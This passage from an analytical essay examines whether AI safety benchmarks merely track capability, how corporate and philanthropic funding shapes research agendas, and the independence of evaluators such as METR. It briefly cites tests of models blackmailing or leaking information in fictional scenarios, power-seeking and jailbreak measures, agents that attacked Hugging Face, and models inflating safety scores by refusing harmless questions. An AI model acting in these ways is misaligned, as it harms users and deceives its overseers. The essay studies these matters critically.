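But there are many exceptions. TruthfulQA is about misinformation, a present-day harm, and scores on it closely track general ability. So do scores on the version of BBQ that gives the model enough information to answer. As models become more capable, they score worse on several benchmarks connected with catastrophe. Besides the weapons tests, these include a set of questions about advanced AI risks (−0.43) and a measure of power-seeking in text games (−0.46).

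Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether 21 newer models would avoid blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44).

Whether a safety benchmark reflects general ability depends more on the type of test than on the type of harm. More capable models tend to score higher on tests with correct answers, whether the questions are about ethics, medicine or physics. General ability is a less reliable predictor of scores on tests of how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction for the ethics benchmarks, but warn against relying on it without checking how closely each test's scores track general ability.

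The weapons tests also have correct answers, and their correlations are negative only because the researchers reversed the scores so that knowing less would count as safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 might be judged less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design. A company can't present ordinary progress as safety on such a test, because such progress makes the score worse. It could still benefit from the result if, as some critics think, frightening warnings advertise a powerful product.

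Developers can also weaken the link between benchmark scores and ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from the same weapons benchmark. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model would have looked safer than its knowledge implied. Refusing may be a real safeguard, but refusing quiz questions doesn't show that the model would refuse a persistent attacker.

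### A newer and broader test

Desai and colleagues collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after dropping those with unreliable or tightly clustered scores. They checked whether tests meant to measure the same thing ranked models in the same order. Ability tests mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often didn't, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The name of a safety benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what it measures. Disagreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is bad, because a term like "bias" covers many different problems.

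Their results only weakly support Ren and colleagues' main point. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to ability than to other kinds of safety benchmark, ignoring whether the relationship was positive or negative. But the average difference was just 0.04 overall and 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards, so the effect is small, though it doesn't depend on old models.

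The evidence about BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is stronger. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be sexist, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more strongly related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

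The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions with enough information to answer them, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported accuracy on these comparison questions as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues criticised this in 2024. Desai and colleagues looked at eleven releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that BBQ accuracy was still reported for three of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6.

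This is good evidence that companies report a weak measure of a present-day harm, but not that they chose it to mislead. BBQ is well known and cheap to run, and reporting it makes a new model easy to compare with older ones.

In another bias test, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from details that include their race and sex, and its score falls if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may score worse. Greater ability therefore lowers scores on some bias benchmarks and raises them on others, and a company can choose the ones that suit it.

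### What a high correlation can show

When models' safety scores correlate highly with their general ability, someone who already knows how capable the models are will learn little more from the scores. The safety work behind them may still have been worthwhile.

All 26 chat models in the main analysis had already been trained to follow instructions, so comparing them can't show how much safer that training made them. Similarly, comparing cars that all have seat belts can't show what seat belts do, and the differences in deaths may depend mostly on the cars' weight. To measure the training's effect, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it.

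Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant would help, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easier way to raise the score. They want safety benchmarks whose scores don't rise much with general ability.

Their comparison of base and chat models hints that developers' choices matter. Resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation with general ability of −0.79 in base models and −0.31 in chat models. More capable base models tended to be easier to misuse, but ability mattered less in chat models, which had been trained further. However, the two groups weren't exactly matched, and other differences between them are harder to explain. For the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation was 0.31 in base models and −0.37 in chat models.

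Ability can also reduce harm directly. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug is safer if the answer is right, whether that is due to safety research or a larger training budget. The company would mislead people only if it credited the increase in ability to its safety work, or implied that the model had become safer in general. The same increase may make the model more useful to someone building a weapon.

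A low correlation with general capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A benchmark could therefore rank models exactly by capability even if the best model scored only one point more than the worst, which would give a company very little to advertise.

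Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with researchers' wish for grants and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. These explanations are plausible, but the study uses test scores and has no internal documents or interviews that would show why a company chose a benchmark. It therefore provides evidence about the substance of safety work but almost no evidence of motive.

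### How much the sample matters

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0 to 0.7, so the line between "low" and "high" correlations is much less definite than it looks. The interval should probably be even wider, because eight of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and shared much of their design.

The models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Very weak models fail nearly everything, so including them raises the correlations between scores on different tests. The correlations could be much lower among the leading companies' newest models, which are closer in ability.

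When Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, one measure from R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. They also thought they had found a trade-off between this measure and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

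The scoring method also matters. The correlation that fell to 0.16 was for the share of safe records a model correctly called safe. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with the same knowledge test was 0.71. R-Judge's official score is worse than both measures in one respect, because a program that calls every record unsafe gets 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who describe their analyses as exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark. Their results are more useful as a warning about small samples than as an estimate of how ability affects safety.

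Companies can also improve some safety scores without improving either safety or ability. In tests by Desai and colleagues, models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless ones (a correlation of −0.42). A company that reports only the first score could raise it by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. Reporting both scores for the same model before and after safety training, alongside those of rival models with similar ability, would be more convincing.

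## How funding steers research without corrupting researchers

Universities do much of the research on AI's harms, and their researchers don't usually need a company's permission to publish. But companies choose which of them receive corporate grants, computing power and access to models. If those choices favour some topics, the field can shift towards them through a selection effect, in which funding and hiring change what the field studies without any researcher changing their mind. This is a milder accusation than bribery, but it is harder to check because every paper involved may be honest and competent.

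### Good research on other causes

Tobacco companies provide the best-documented case of an industry using sound research to protect itself. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how the companies responded to evidence that smoking causes lung disease by promoting research on other possible causes, including asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage. When the dispute moved to second-hand smoke, they publicised radon, pesticides and household chemicals as possible causes of illness in smokers' spouses. Several of these do damage lungs, and research on them was worth doing.

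Historians can describe the tobacco companies' purpose with confidence because they have read the companies' files. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a paper about research on exposure to second-hand smoke, says that only the release of millions of pages of internal documents made it possible to examine how the industry produced science to support its lobbying.

More recently, Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and publicised exercise research by others. Both drew attention to inactivity as a cause of obesity. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the company in 2017 without accusing anyone of fraud or bad science.

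O'Connor and Freeborn use probability to explain how accurate research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Someone who is sneezing may have a cold or may be reacting to pollen. Learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. Research on exercise can change beliefs about sugary drinks in the same way.

In their example, a reader thinks a population has an 80% chance of consuming a lot of sugary drinks and, independently, an 80% chance of being sedentary. The reader puts the chance of rising obesity at about 84%. New research then persuades the reader that a sedentary population has a 90% chance of rising obesity without sugary drinks and a 95% chance with them. If the overall figure stays at 84%, sedentary populations account for about 75 points of it (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.752). The reader can then give sugary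 drinks at most a 53% chance of raising obesity in an active population (0.084 ÷ 0.16), although nobody has said anything false about them.

This reasoning applies only when two causes compete to explain the same outcome, which extinction and biased lending do not. Learning that AI might escape human control gives readers no reason to think lending models are fairer than they seemed, so the tobacco case supports the distraction hypothesis less than critics sometimes assume.

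It fits better when one AI harm has several possible causes. If a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot, excellent research on teenage loneliness could shift blame away from a design that keeps users talking. Similarly, research on criminals who misuse a model could make the developer's weak safeguards seem less important.

### The dispute over sugar

The sugar industry's funding of research on fat is a popular example of the same tactic, but historians disagree about it. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz studied internal documents from the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group. The foundation sponsored its first project on heart disease in 1965, a literature review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. The foundation set the review's objective and received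 drafts, and the published article didn't disclose the foundation's funding.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer found no "sugar conspiracy", according to *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a Columbia University press release reposted by CUNY SPH, Oppenheimer's school of public health. They noted that Harvard scientists had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry paid the same scientists to review the literature only after it learned of these findings. Most experts already blamed fat, and journals didn't then require authors to disclose such funding.

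In their reply, *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues complained that the two historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary instead of the peer-reviewed papers. The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't change the order of events.

On both accounts, the sugar industry funded scientists whose results already suited it. Johns and Oppenheimer treat this as a reason to think the money corrupted nobody, and they are probably right. But an industry that funds only scientists who agree with it can still change which view gets more papers, students and attention. The sugar money may not have changed much, since the theory about fat was already dominant. Producers of fatty foods were also funding research on sugar, which would have offset some of the effect.

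### What sponsorship does to research questions

Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked across many industries for empirical studies of how corporate sponsorship affects which questions researchers ask. They searched three databases and found 36 studies published up to September 2017. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their review.

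Nineteen of the studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to prioritise products and activities that companies can sell. For example, medical companies favour drugs and devices, and food companies favour single nutrients over whole diets because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it. These studies didn't follow researchers over time, so they can't show whether a grant changed anyone's topic or went to somebody already working on it.

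Seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents describe plans to set research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, and to promote those agendas through conferences and committees. This is strong evidence of intent, but these industries may not be typical, because the industries whose files become public are often those that have behaved worst.

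The other ten studies asked researchers about their own experience. Those who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, so selection isn't the only way funding steers research. Researchers' opinions about whether industry should influence research agendas mostly matched whether they accepted its money, which is a good reason not to rely on opinions alone.

Fabbri and colleagues also examined research sponsored by food companies. About 40% of the projects were about physical inactivity and 10% about highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by Mars, the chocolate maker, had disclosed enough detail to study, so the figures may not be representative of companies that disclose less.

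Some researchers think the worry is exaggerated. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies that found no significant skew from the commercialisation of research and others that did. It criticises both groups for relying on interviews, surveys or case studies, since researchers may not notice what influences their choices. In *What, Me Worry?* (2021), the philosopher Bennett Holman reports that specialists in research policy generally find partnerships between universities and industry beneficial, while philosophers of science almost always find them harmful. Both views could be right if partnerships produce more research but narrow the range of topics studied.

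### The heart-drug disaster

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how funding can bias a field without biasing anyone in it. Its opening example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Arrhythmias came before most heart attacks, so many doctors in the 1980s assumed that the drugs would prevent heart attacks. In 1989, results from a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

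Cardiologists had disagreed beforehand about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to treat only high-risk patients and measure whether they survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias. Arrhythmia studies took days or weeks and made the drugs look better, while survival studies took years and cost far more.

Drug companies worked with Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should judge the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Speakers called survival studies unreasonably expensive and criticised Lown's system for grading patients. Researchers who disagreed attended but didn't present.

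Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts but didn't attack him. Researchers with views that suited the companies better kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, scientists without industry money were using arrhythmia suppression as their measure too.

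Morganroth had favoured this measure before the companies paid him, and his views didn't change afterwards. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which people protecting a sponsor would be unlikely to do. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that the researchers had conflicts of interest but don't consider these the main cause.

Money can bias individual studies as well. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, studies funded by the drug, tobacco, food or chemical industry tend to favour the sponsor's product, even after researchers allow for other biases in the methods. Rules against such bias would be worth having, but they wouldn't have stopped the companies from choosing Morganroth over Lown.

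### The selection model

A reader might suspect that the money influenced the cardiologists unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which money can't change what any researcher believes. They adapted it from an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

In the main simulations, 20 researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, shares the results with colleagues, and revises their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

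The researchers measure success in different ways, so two people who test the same drug can get different success rates. A company gives extra trials to anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above its true value. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying researcher k is

Eₖ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₁₉)

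where E is the number of trials that each of the 19 remaining researchers runs per round. A typical researcher runs 75. With 100 extra trials from the company, that becomes 175, and newcomers are more than twice as likely to copy the method.

The company's money immediately adds favourable data to what everyone reads, and over time it increases the number of researchers who use the method that produces such data. Even modest funding significantly reduced the chance that the group would agree on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced it further. The money had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select.

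Even with no company involved, differences in method alone sometimes led the group to choose the worse treatment, and funding aggravated this problem.

A model like this shows that selection can be enough to bias a field, but not how often that happens. It also leaves out the arguments real scientists have about whether a colleague's method is any good. In cardiology, scientists eventually ran the trial that settled the question.

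### From methods to topics

Holman and Bruner's model is about how researchers measure success, but the AI critics object to which subjects researchers study. The following invented example extends the model's idea to the choice of subject.

Suppose 30 of a field's 100 researchers work on a topic that companies like, and everyone produces one paper a year. Company funding then doubles the output of those 30, giving 60 papers on the favoured topic and 70 on everything else. If universities hire in proportion to output, the next generation will have 60/130, or 46%, working on the favoured topic. For any starting share p, the next share is

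p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

The share rises from 30% to 46% after one round, 63% after two and 77% after three, even though nobody has changed topic and universities have simply hired productive people.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If funding raised output by a fifth instead of doubling it, the share would reach only 43% after three rounds. Each round also replaces the whole field, which takes decades in practice. If universities replaced a tenth of their researchers each year and funding still doubled output, the favoured topic would take about ten years to reach 47%.

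Holman and Bruner found that independent funding makes the bias worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. They compare two policies for a public funder. Under the first, the funder supports the most productive researchers and counts all their work, including what a company paid for. A researcher whose method suits the company can then benefit twice, because company-funded work helps them qualify for public money. Under the second, the funder doesn't count industry-funded work.

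The next table extends the invented example by adding an independent funder that spends as much as the companies do in each round.

| Independent funder's policy | Share after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent funder | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| Funds whoever produces most | 56% | 79% | 92% |
| Ignores company-funded output, so funds everyone equally | 43% | 56% | 68% |
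| Funds only the other topics | 38% | 43% | 46% |

A funder that rewards output accelerates the shift, even though it has no preference about topics. Ignoring company-funded output helps a little. Here it means funding everyone equally, because all the researchers would produce the same amount without the companies. Even a funder that spends its whole budget on the other topics only slows the favoured topic's growth, and that topic would eventually settle at half the field.

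The companies would still be improving the field if the favoured topic were the more important one, and somebody who fears extinction may think alignment research is more important. The example shows how money can change a field's priorities without anyone having to defend the new ones. Philanthropists who fund by topic can have the same effect.

### Company money in academic AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that 59% of papers in leading journals about AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). The figure dates from before chatbots became a mass product. Even researchers who wrote about technology's harms often had links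 to the industry, but those links alone don't show that anyone wrote a different paper because of them.

Gnewuch and Ruas studied AI research more broadly, using 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022, with about 1.8 million citations from these papers and 2.3 million to them. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, which is more precise than looking at authors' employers but misses any support the authors didn't mention.

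The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that some companies had stopped submitting to conferences and were publishing on their own websites. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies were the declared funders of about half of all papers, and industry of about a tenth. The industry figure includes companies outside Big Tech, since it covers any funder that was neither public nor non-profit.

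| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The most useful figures are the medians. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, almost twice the median for papers with public or non-profit funding. The paper labels these figures as covering the last five years, but the counts add up to its full set of 49,811.

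The paper's headline comparison is less reliable. In it, 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so the threshold for "high impact" is 570 citations in one group and 893 in another. The index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing one by the other favors small groups, and the industry-funded group is by far the smallest.

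Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and wrote that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation explained is actually the square of the correlation, about 1.8%, so a paper's type of funding helps very little in predicting how often it is cited.

The evidence that industry-funded research is insular, meaning that it mostly cites itself, is weaker than the paper's full title suggests. The share of citations going to industry-funded papers was about two percentage points higher in other industry-funded papers than the average for all types of funding. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favoured their own category even more. Industry-funded papers did cite a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding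 and 72% for unfunded papers.

The preference for recent work is also small. Industry-funded research cited papers that were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for research with public or non-profit money and 5.08 for unfunded research. The first gap, about seven weeks, could easily come from differences in subject. Language processing and computer vision made up well over half of the industry-funded papers, and the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017.

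The higher citation counts fit one part of the selection model, in which funded researchers become more visible and others follow them. They also fit simpler explanations. Companies may fund people who were already doing the best work, and their money may pay for larger experiments, which give more convincing results. Companies also release widely cited tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

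But better quality wouldn't rule out selection. Morganroth was a capable scientist, and the companies still chose him because of his method. The important comparison is between equally good researchers who work on different topics. A study could follow people who narrowly won a company's grant and people who narrowly missed one, and record what they and their students work on ten years later. Citation counts aren't enough, because they measure how many people used a paper but not whether anyone chose a topic because of it.

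### Dependence on computing power and models

Acknowledgements record money better than they record other kinds of help. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that companies also support researchers with computing power, data, expertise and access to models. Large companies control much of what modern AI research needs.

This dependence may favour some topics even if a company approves every request. A researcher with ordinary access to a model can send it thousands of test questions in an afternoon, and may have a paper on jailbreaks or a new benchmark within months. A researcher who wants to know whether a lender treats its customers fairly needs the lender's records, and may have to wait years to see who repays. If universities reward output, the first researcher will probably get more job offers and students.

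The heart-drug researchers faced a similar choice between a quick measure and a slow one. Suppressing arrhythmias turned out to be a poor proxy for survival, and a high benchmark score may be a poor proxy for safety in real use. But the drug companies promoted the quick measure, while AI researchers might prefer quick tests of models whoever funded them. Few papers from either companies or universities deal with what happens after deployment, and this preference would explain that at least as well as corporate steering would.

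A company that can withdraw access to its models can also affect what researchers are willing to publish without threatening anyone, because they know they will need the next model too. That would be ordinary self-censorship, which the selection model leaves out by design. Models that anyone can download reduce this pressure, as would the public computing facilities that Gnewuch and Ruas recommend.

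### Where the tobacco comparison falls short

Critics of AI companies have no collection of documents comparable to the tobacco files. They have only accounts from a small number of current and former employees, mostly about whether a company let its own staff publish. Those accounts provide little evidence of why the same companies funded one university researcher rather than another.

It is hard to show that a company planned to steer research without internal documents. But the selection model doesn't require a plan. A manager could produce the whole effect by funding work the company finds useful, and might never write anything incriminating. Internal documents would therefore be much better evidence about motive than about research agendas. Complete lists of applications, including the rejected ones, with their topics and reviewers' scores, would tell us more about agendas. It would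 be good evidence of selection if proposals on bias or job loss scored as well as proposals on alignment but got less money.

The research also differs in content. Tobacco companies promoted findings that made cigarettes look less dangerous, while much of the safety research AI companies support examines how their own models could deceive people, help criminals or escape control. A company that wanted only to protect its product would have little reason to pay for this. It could still prefer that attention go to these dangers rather than others, especially if it can present itself as the one to solve them, but that is a less serious charge than the one against tobacco companies.

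Few studies separate safety research from the rest of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas's figures cover everything from image recognition to web search, and end in 2022. Strauss and colleagues looked at safety, but they grouped papers by their authors' employers, so a university paper with a company grant counts as a university paper. If corporate grants had already moved universities towards the companies' preferred topics, the two groups would look more alike and the comparison would understate the companies' influence. To measure that influence, researchers would have to separate university safety papers with company money, credits or special access from those without.

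## Who pays outside safety groups and evaluators

Private donors were paying for research on existential risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects. OpenAI started that December, and Anthropic in 2021. The field's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a priority in 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese went through its grants in 2023 and counted about $336 million for AI safety.

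Donors were funding AI safety work before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI can't have invented the concern. This weakens the claim that the companies created the field to distract people, though OpenAI could still have found the concern useful later.

Some of the same donors helped create the companies. Musk co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and received a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had given to safety research for years, led Anthropic's first funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. So the early grants are good evidence that the donors' concern was sincere, but they do little to show that outside groups are independent of the companies now.

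### Safety money and money for present-day harms

The published sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading, but they give an idea of scale.

| Funder | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million, planned over five months of 2025 | Technical safety research |
| British government | £100 million, announced in 2023 | The taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute |
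| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million, announced in 2023 | Independent safety research |
| OpenAI | $10 million, announced in 2023 | Grants for research on controlling superhuman AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years, announced in 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security |

The two industry funds are small compared with the others, and philanthropists contributed to both. Industry-linked funding could grow quickly, though. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes protecting people from AI's risks. One per cent of that would be $250 million. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a researcher it funds would depend indirectly on how well OpenAI does.

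Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, mostly funds work on the harms that critics say donors neglect. Its pledge averages $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy's 2025 plan would come to $96 million a year at the same pace. The comparison is rough, because Open Philanthropy also pays for policy work and training, while some of Humanity AI's money goes to education and the arts. Still, a pledge this large would be surprising if talk of extinction had persuaded foundations to abandon work on present-day harms, though they might have given even more without such talk.

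### Donors who own shares in the companies

In a 12 September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Two days later, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR had a financial conflict of interest and called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post had drawn nearly five million views, but said it had not checked his claims.

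Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two organisations that support METR: Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. He found METR's reviews of Anthropic curiously positive. He also alleged that the same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that its alarming stories about AI raise the value of the shares.

According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. For comparison, Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. The filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments under general headings.

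Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Tarbell acknowledged that most of its funding as of 2025 had come from Coefficient Giving but said donors didn't control its reporting.

Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge of personal enrichment, but the foundation still has an interest because it can give away more if its shares rise. For this to bias METR, though, its staff would have to expect to lose grants over a harsh report. Bass's case, as Protos describes it, is about ownership and includes no example of a donor pressuring METR. Donors who fear AI might well be angrier about a lenient report than a harsh one. METR also has other backers. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference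 organiser TED, committed about $17 million to it.

Some observers compared the arrangement to the affairs of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though nobody accused Amodei of stealing from customers. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had promised more than $100 million to AI safety and other causes before the exchange collapsed in 2022, and groups that had counted on the money lost it. FTX had also invested heavily in Anthropic. A safety group whose donors hold most of their wealth in AI shares risks a similar loss if those shares fall.

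Gifts from company staff will probably strengthen the link. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees at AI companies expect to become rich when their employers go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that too few organisations are ready to receive this money. He is writing about political advocacy in Washington, where a handful of groups with much the same tactics would get most of the gifts. Employees who give to people they already know and agree with could narrow research in the same way, even if no company has any say in the grants.

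### METR's dependence on money, access and jobs

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded what became METR, partly because she thought someone neutral should develop tests of AI. She told TIME, for its article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months (CNBC, 2026). Protos doubled the second figure to get $142 million a year. That estimate is probably misleading, because donors' commitments often cover several years and METR may not repeat six unusually good months.

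METR took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to CNBC. METR states in its conflict policy that it has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company. That wording would allow other payments from developers, but METR also says it accepts no funding from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise be a considerable expense.

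With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for ordinary use. It could look for another donor if one withdrew, but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's records. METR therefore depends on the companies more for access than for money, so Bass's allegation about money concerns the less serious problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this point more strongly. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, while a bank can't throw out its supervisor. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check and that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The first conclusion is fair if a check has to be able to stop something. Still, METR can publish what it learns, which outsiders without access can't do.

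Staff may also hesitate to offend a company that could later employ them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this to regulators who take jobs at firms they used to oversee. They add that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell. Social ties matter too because the field is small. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. But former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, and, as Barnes's history shows, they don't always leave on good terms.

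### A report its host could have disliked

Two reports from November 2026 allow a partial test of whether METR is too lenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

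Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had told prospective shareholders only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra was speaking for herself and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, but if METR were afraid of losing access, it would presumably have discouraged her from writing this.

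These disagreements make it harder to call METR a rubber stamp, but they aren't a very demanding test because the finding wasn't clearly bad for business. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That would alarm someone worried about runaway AI but might please an investor. It would be more telling if Anthropic kept giving METR access after METR reported that a profitable model's safeguards didn't work.

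Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say so, and to say whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Helping others speed up is a real danger if acceleration is risky, but it also gives Anthropic a stronger reason to withhold more important evidence.

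### From the September pledges to signed agreements

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a weaker promise, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. None of these commitments settled who would pay evaluators, what they could see or who would control publication.

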